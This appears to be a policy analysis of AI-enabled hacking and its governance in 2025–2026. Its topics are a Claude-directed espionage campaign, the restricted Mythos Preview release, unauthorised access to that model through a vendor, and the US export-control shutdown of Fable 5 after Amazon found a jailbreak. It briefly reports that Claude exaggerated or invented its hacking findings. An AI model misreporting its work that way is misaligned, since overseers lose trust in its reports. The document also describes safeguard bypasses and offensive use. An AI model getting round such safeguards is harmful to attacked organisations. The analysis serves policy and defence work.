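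Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. The 80 to 90% figure therefore covers only the work done after the framework was built. A person also had to review Claude's results before the next stage, partly because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Klein still thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

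The attribution to China is harder for outsiders to check. Klein said that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, that their targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and that they worked office hours and took weekends off. He kept some of the evidence private. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested that they may have wanted the publicity.

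Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. That is a reasonable answer for those organisations, but Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that others could not tell whether they had been victims too. Anthropic's September 2026 report did publish indicators for several cases, including internet addresses that the attackers had used.

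On November 26, within two weeks of the public report, three Republican chairmen in the U.S. House of Representatives asked Anthropic to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). At the hearing on December 17, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, asked for stronger channels for developers and the government to exchange signs of misuse. Owners of critical infrastructure already had such channels. One of the chairmen, Josh Brecheen, asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic. Graham said he was no expert on the department's components and offered to follow up.

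The existing channels were under strain. CISA, part of that department, had lost hundreds of employees in 2025, according to Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, was due to expire the following month.

Better channels for sharing information might not be enough. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee says that detecting an attack in two weeks is fast, but notes that the attackers could keep working throughout. He argues that sharing information helps people coordinate with each other, while attacks now run at machine speed. He also argues that the early stages of such an attack happen inside the AI service, where the target's security team can't see them. That is true of research and planning but not of scanning, which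 reaches the target's own network.

### Identity checks for security professionals

Penetration testers and attackers make similar requests, so a developer that blocks both will lose many of the defenders it wants to help. One solution is to check who is asking. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added higher tiers for people who could show that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. For Project Glasswing, which began in April, Anthropic chose organisations instead of taking individual applicants.

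OpenAI's programme creates records that ordinary accounts don't have:

- Individuals show a government ID and go through a "know your customer" check, similar to the one at a bank, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
- Businesses name their organisation and a contact person, explain how they plan to use the access, and sign legal attestations. OpenAI makes these answers part of the contract.
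- Approval applies to a particular organisation or workspace and a particular project, as OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* explains. The programme has since become Daybreak Access, with tiers called Blue and Red.

If a firm said it would test its own products and then probed a stranger's network, an investigator could compare the application with the usage logs. An authority with a suspicion would also have a named person to call, but the records belong to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*, the company gave CAISI and UK AISI access to one of the programme's models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. They can't learn who else uses the model by testing it.

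An identity check also covers only the person or organisation that took it. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reports the analyst Avivah Litan's objection that an earlier OpenAI check for business customers, introduced that year, verified organisations but not their individual users. Theft is a bigger problem. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials with which a customer's software calls a model. The requests appeared to Anthropic to come from the keys' legitimate owners. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to steal than a password.

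### Privacy and government access

The records that help investigators find attackers also contain everyone else's conversations. In the example of 10 million requests, more than 99.9% of the alarms concern innocent requests, so an authority with direct access to the flagged messages would mostly be reading those of people who had done nothing wrong. The authority might also use the messages for purposes other than catching hackers. CISA, an obvious recipient for developers' warnings, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. At the December hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez accused the department of keeping Chicago police records in violation of rules against domestic espionage, and of using AI to review people's social media.

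Long retention worries customers even if no government asks for the data, as the objections to Anthropic's 30-day storage of Fable 5 traffic showed. Developers reply that they need stored records to recognise slow or scattered attacks. The Vietnam campaign supports this argument but also shows how hard it is to choose a limit. If Anthropic had kept only 30 days of records, an investigator who discovered the campaign in its ninth month would have found records of about a ninth of it.

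Limiting government access to user data is easier than limiting what developers keep. A developer can send an authority the attackers' internet addresses and account details without handing over anyone else's conversations, and most of the indicators that Anthropic and OpenAI say they share are of this kind. The developer still keeps the conversations, so a court could order their disclosure or a thief could steal them.

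## The restricted release of Mythos Preview, April and May 2026

Anthropic itself chose the users of Claude Mythos Preview, rather than screening applicants with identity checks. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, it gave access to about 50 organisations that would look for flaws in important software, and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

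Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it was safe to run inside the company. In their tests, the model found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote exploits for many of them with little human help. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, gives examples. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

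Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and then join them together. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could rarely do this. When Anthropic had it try to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, although in a test version of Firefox without some of its usual defences.

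No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale. CMS concludes that the law left the decision broadly to the developer's discretion. Anthropic's own framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it either, according to the system card in which the company describes the model's abilities and dangers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners were three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three makers of chips or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could scan their own systems and open-source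 software, for defensive purposes only. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the findings.

Anthropic's classifiers sorted suspicious use of the model into three categories:

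- prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, which are very rarely innocent;
- high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which have some innocent purposes but could do serious harm;
- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which are often innocent.

Anthropic planned to block the first category and much of the second on a public model. It blocked neither for Glasswing, because defenders sometimes need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The classifiers only raised alarms, so Anthropic's choice of partners was the main protection against misuse.

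A short list makes those alarms much easier to interpret. On a public service, an investigator who sees someone writing an exploit has to work out whether the person is a penetration tester or a thief. If the alarm comes from Cisco's account, Anthropic knows whom to call and roughly which software Cisco should be testing. But Anthropic's list named organisations, and each one decided which of its employees could use the model. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people probably had access.

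Governments and the public couldn't see the full list of users because Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so organisations at launch, and its agreements with partners contained confidentiality terms. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the partners had asked for these terms. In mid-May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share their findings. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that they could share them with regulators, industry bodies, open-source maintainers and the press, among others. For the first five or six weeks, then, Anthropic was the only obvious source for an authority that wanted a full list of users.

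The selection also put defenders who weren't on the list at a disadvantage. That spring, OpenAI instead offered its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of vetted defenders. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* describes the implicit argument that most critical infrastructure stays under-defended if only a few large organisations get the best tools. But OpenAI's model was less capable at finding flaws, so the two companies were not taking the same risk.

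### How large the jump was

Some people doubted that the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the launch "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security expert, called the launch "very much a PR play" but added that the people panicking about its implications were right.

UK AISI was able to test Mythos Preview, and began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many in sequence.

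UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network and would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In three attempts it took over the entire network, which no model had done before.

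The network was an easy target in some ways, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The sample was also small, and three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

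A bigger problem with using these results to judge Glasswing was that they came from an earlier version of the model than the one the partners had. The UK AI Security Institute later tested a newer version and reported that it did considerably better. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack, on a network that includes industrial control equipment.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
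|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

An authority that had stopped after the first test would have underestimated the model in use, even though its name had not changed.

The two versions also explain some of the public disagreement. People who noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview were often looking at scores from the earlier version, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index, which mostly measures how well models write exploits. On that index, the version that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a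 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached that version's score around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, and the totals exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for a huge amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The best counterexample is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

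Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That saves a lot of work, because people have to check every report. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and checking and fixing them had become harder than finding them.

This evidence supports Anthropic's reason for restricting the model, which was mainly about exploits. It also suggests the restriction could give defenders months rather than years of extra time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

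### Unauthorised access through a vendor

The list failed to keep outsiders away from Mythos Preview on its first day, April 7, when a handful of people in a private chat group on Discord, a messaging service, got into the model. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, and guessed where the model was located online.

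Bloomberg first reported the story about two weeks later. It relied on a person familiar with the matter and on documentation its reporters had viewed, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The group had used the model since the launch and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

Anthropic confirmed much less, telling Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic's statement reads as if it learned of the access from somebody else's report, though it may have detected the group earlier and said nothing.

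The classifiers might not have helped, because they looked for hacking and the group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. An outsider's harmless requests look much like those of a partner's employee. To catch the group, Anthropic or its vendor would have had to notice that unauthorized people were logging in.

Lindner argued that if a random group on Discord could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, and not every foreign spy has a contractor's inside access. But a state intelligence service would have had more resources than the group and a stronger reason to keep quiet. His other point, that each new organisation with access made a leak more likely, soon became a political issue.

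As with a stolen account, California's incident law would not have required a report.

### The White House objection

Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, bringing the total to about 120. On April 29 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed the plan, and an administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials opposed it because they worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government.

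The National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, was among the officials who believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. But an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing new participants with the government.

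The worry about misuse is understandable, since the Discord group had gained access three weeks earlier. The government worried about computing power because it was a customer itself, and this gave it a reason to keep even trustworthy defenders off the list. A hospital network that wanted to check its software, for example, would have competed with the NSA for the same machines.

Officials told Anthropic that they disagreed, and no public account of the objection mentions a statute or a written order. But Anthropic had good reasons to listen. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the two were fighting in court. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive action that could let other agencies use Anthropic's models despite the label. A private objection can thus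 have considerable force, but it leaves an excluded company with no published criteria to meet and no decision to appeal.

The government also had trouble settling its own access. When federal agencies asked in April whether they could use Mythos Preview, the Office of Management and Budget said it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agency technology leaders were still complaining on June 10 that they had no clear direction from the White House. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, traced part of the confusion to the Pentagon dispute. She told Axios that when the government regulates by contract, the agency that negotiates the contract effectively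 sets policy for the whole administration, and agencies that dislike the result look for exceptions.

On June 2 Anthropic nevertheless announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. This was roughly twice as many as the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others, but does not explain how the two sides resolved the objection. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. This partly addresses the concern about misuse, though the weak point in April had been one of Anthropic's own vendors.

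### Financial supervisors

Most other authorities had no model to test and no relationship with Anthropic. Financial supervisors, who worry that an attack on one bank could spread to others, went to the banks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the largest American banks to discuss Mythos. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, praised the meeting in a speech on May 1 and said that banks of all sizes were concerned about getting access.

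Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey warned in April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". At the end of May, British banks still had not worked out how to get access to the model. Bailey argued that countries could not handle the problem separately, because their banking systems are closely connected. Experts at the International Monetary Fund warned that extreme losses from a cyberattack could leave banks short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency.

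A supervisor can learn a good deal about how prepared banks are by talking to them. A bank knows how long it takes to install a patch, which old systems it depends on and whether it has seen more attacks lately. JPMorganChase, a Glasswing launch partner, could also have described what the model found in the bank's software, as far as its agreement with Anthropic allowed.

But a bank didn't know who else had the model or what they asked it to do. Only Anthropic saw the classifiers' alarms. A hacked bank, like other victims, would seldom have known whether an AI model had helped the intruder, and no bank could have told a supervisor about the Discord group. Supervisors were learning about the possible victims of misuse, which helps limit the damage but does little to show whether misuse is happening.

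The European Commission was in a similar position, because the EU had little part in the early discussions about Mythos. CMS also said it was unclear whether the AI Act would cover a model that its developer blocked in the EU, even if someone elsewhere used it to hack European systems.

### CAISI's testing agreements

In the United States, CAISI had more direct access to the developers. On August 29, 2024, when it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according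 to MeriTalk.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, less than a week after news of the White House objection. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that it can measure what a model can do when unrestricted. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can run tests in classified settings. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) notes that officials review the models but do not block them. By early July the government was pressing Meta to join.

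On paper, the agreements have covered models after release since 2024, and the 2026 announcement includes "post-deployment assessment". This is valuable because CAISI can retest a model after it changes, as Mythos Preview did.

Such tests don't show who is using a model, though, and neither of NIST's announcements mentions customer lists, usage logs or a duty to report incidents. The 2026 announcement refers to information-sharing in general terms, so a developer could share this kind of information voluntarily.

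## The US order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

CAISI's testing agreements relied on developers' cooperation, and so did Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Ten days later, however, his Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone worldwide.

### Executive Order 14409

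The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA, the president's science adviser and others.

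The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes this as a month before public release. The framework's text instead counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which comes before public release.

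All of these provisions apply before release. They don't mention usage records, reports of misuse or the withdrawal of a model already on sale. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws and directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who hack with AI, but neither measure gives officials a way to monitor a particular model.

The order also states that nothing in its section on models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This only stops officials from using that section as the basis for a licensing scheme. A later section preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, including export control. Even if the order had promised not to license AI models at all, Anthropic couldn't have enforced that promise, because the order creates no rights that a company can assert against the government in court.

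### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards meant to block hacking. Mythos 5, which is for a limited group of users, has some of them lifted. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the launch.

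Some officials were already unhappy with Anthropic over who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

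Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly notified the company. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

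Friday, June 12, went roughly as follows. The first two times come from people on Anthropic's side.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives |
| About 10 pm | Both models are offline |

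The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, quotes Politico's account of three calls between Amodei and about half a dozen senior officials. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official said the administration imposed export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic disputed this, saying that officials had set a deadline and had neither begged nor asked.

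These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the letter came almost three hours after the 90 minutes ran out, leaving time for both an ultimatum and a long argument. They do conflict about the morning. An official told Axios that the government was already talking to Anthropic then.

Officials seem to have known that the restriction would cut off American users too. According to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's post, collected in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him that a ban on foreign use meant the model couldn't be available at all.

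On Saturday, presidential adviser David Sacks publicly defended the restriction and said that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". By Sunday, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington.

### How access became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sends these letters to tell individual companies that they need a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without a public rulemaking. BIS has used these letters fairly often to restrict chip sales to China, usually to particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

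The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States that the law treats as exports to that person's home country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed export rule exempts green-card holders and certain protected persons.

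Applied to ordinary users, the wording has some odd results:

| User | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Canadian developer in Toronto | Yes |
| A British engineer in San Francisco on a work visa | Yes |
| A French citizen in Chicago with a green card | No |
| An American on a business trip to Paris | Probably, because France is a foreign destination |

Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and immigration status to keep the models running while complying with the letter. An IP address suggests where a user is but doesn't show their nationality. A passport check would not have been enough either, because a French passport, for example, doesn't usually show whether its holder has a green card. Business customers' users would have been harder to check, since one company's software may pass on requests from thousands of employees. Any mistake risked criminal and civil penalties.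 The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic could have applied for licences, but its chances were poor. Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22, a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict exports when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea will use them. Officials review applications under this section "with a presumption of denial", according to the bureau's published text.

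His other authority was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the provision before.

Lawyers disagreed about whether these powers were enough. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The main problem is that people who use a hosted model send prompts and get answers, but the weights never leave the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend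 export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

The government could reply in two ways. First, it could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign company with access could use distillation to extract some of what the model can do. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. With enough work, a skilled engineer can recover something like the source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule covers source code and not finished programs. If the risk of reverse engineering doesn't bring finished programs under the rule, distillation probably shouldn't bring model access under it.

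Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use things like cyberweapons. This avoids the problem of the weights, since the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

Another objection to the order is procedural. The 2018 law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires several agencies to identify emerging technologies together, in a process that includes public notice and comment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licence applications. That may well be true, but it does not explain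 how the models came to be identified as an emerging technology.

### Users and cloud customers

Fable 5 had been public for a little over three days. Anthropic's website now showed a notice that it was unavailable, according to ChinaTalk, a technology podcast and newsletter. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked. Amazon's cloud customers also lost access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

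Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had more to do. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients to look for every tool that might call either model, including tools that automatically switch to the newest version. Such tools could make a company dependent on Fable 5 without anyone there having chosen it. Switching to an older model kept the software running, but the firm warned that contracts or industry rules might require a review first. Customers with only American staff also lost access.

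Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers working from Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the restriction. The company had built its platform around Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

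### Was the shutdown justified?

The officials' case starts from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said since April that models of this class were too dangerous for the public, and it released Fable 5 because it trusted the model's safeguards. If those safeguards failed, anyone with an account might get hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations. Within days, a partner that both sides trusted reported a failure. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it did neither. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the whole affair.

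There is also a good argument for pausing first and investigating later, because Anthropic could put a model back online after a few days, while nobody could undo an attack on a hospital or a bank. Even thezvi, who considers the demand unjustified, thinks Anthropic should have complied once officials would not change their minds.

Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described the bypass only verbally. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking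 Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing a model whenever somebody found one would stop essentially all new releases. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop and to catch the people who used them, which was why it kept Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

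On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better argument about the bypass itself. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutral choice of reviewer, but officials have published no technical analysis that contradicts her. More than 120 security and technology professionals eventually signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restriction, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

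The officials had a stronger case for worrying about future bypasses. A comparison with GPT-5.5 shows that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but not how much a better one would give them. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and an official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar that Mythos had set. The two sides could both be right about the facts. They disagreed about whether one narrow bypass, found so soon after launch, was a good reason to expect a broad one.

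Anthropic could have searched its 30 days of stored traffic to check whether anyone outside Amazon had used the same bypass since June 9. Published accounts of Friday's calls do not mention a request for such a search.

It is also uncertain how much the bypass mattered to the decision. The letter named foreign military intelligence as the risk. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the Fable 5 jailbreak. If the suspected access was a large part of their concern, a perfect fix for the bypass would not have resolved it.

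Some critics suspected that the order was revenge for earlier disputes with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the shutdown as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Sacks denied any connection to the disputes, and no public evidence shows whether there was one.

### Export control as a recall power

The letter was a very fast way to take a dangerous model off the market. It came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, and the models were offline less than five hours later. Neither CAISI nor the EU's AI Office could have done the same in June. The speed depended on Anthropic hosting the models, so a similar letter would not work on an open-weight model.

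The letter was also poorly targeted. Its rule against foreign access took the models away from Americans too, including those defending American networks. It also covered Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned safeguards that Mythos 5 users mostly didn't face. Such letters usually name particular countries or organisations, and this one could have done the same. But Lutnick apparently wanted Fable 5 withdrawn from the public, and a narrower letter would not have done that.

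Lutnick did not have to disclose the evidence behind the order. In a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Kessler later testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. He identified CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments, but did not describe what it had found about Fable 5.

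Before the shutdown, Anthropic could reply only in a few phone calls. Its engineers met officials almost daily afterward, but the models were already suspended and there was no published standard for the company to meet. That month, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, based on third-party assessments and with protection against arbitrary decisions. The June letter was not based on such assessments and included no such protection.

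Defenders lost a tool they were using to find flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that experts also feared developers would remove useful security abilities from future models to avoid the same treatment. Moussouris saw no way to fix the bypass without making the model less useful to defenders. The episode may also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. A researcher who knows that reporting a minor bypass could shut down a model worldwide may well keep quiet or tell only the developer.

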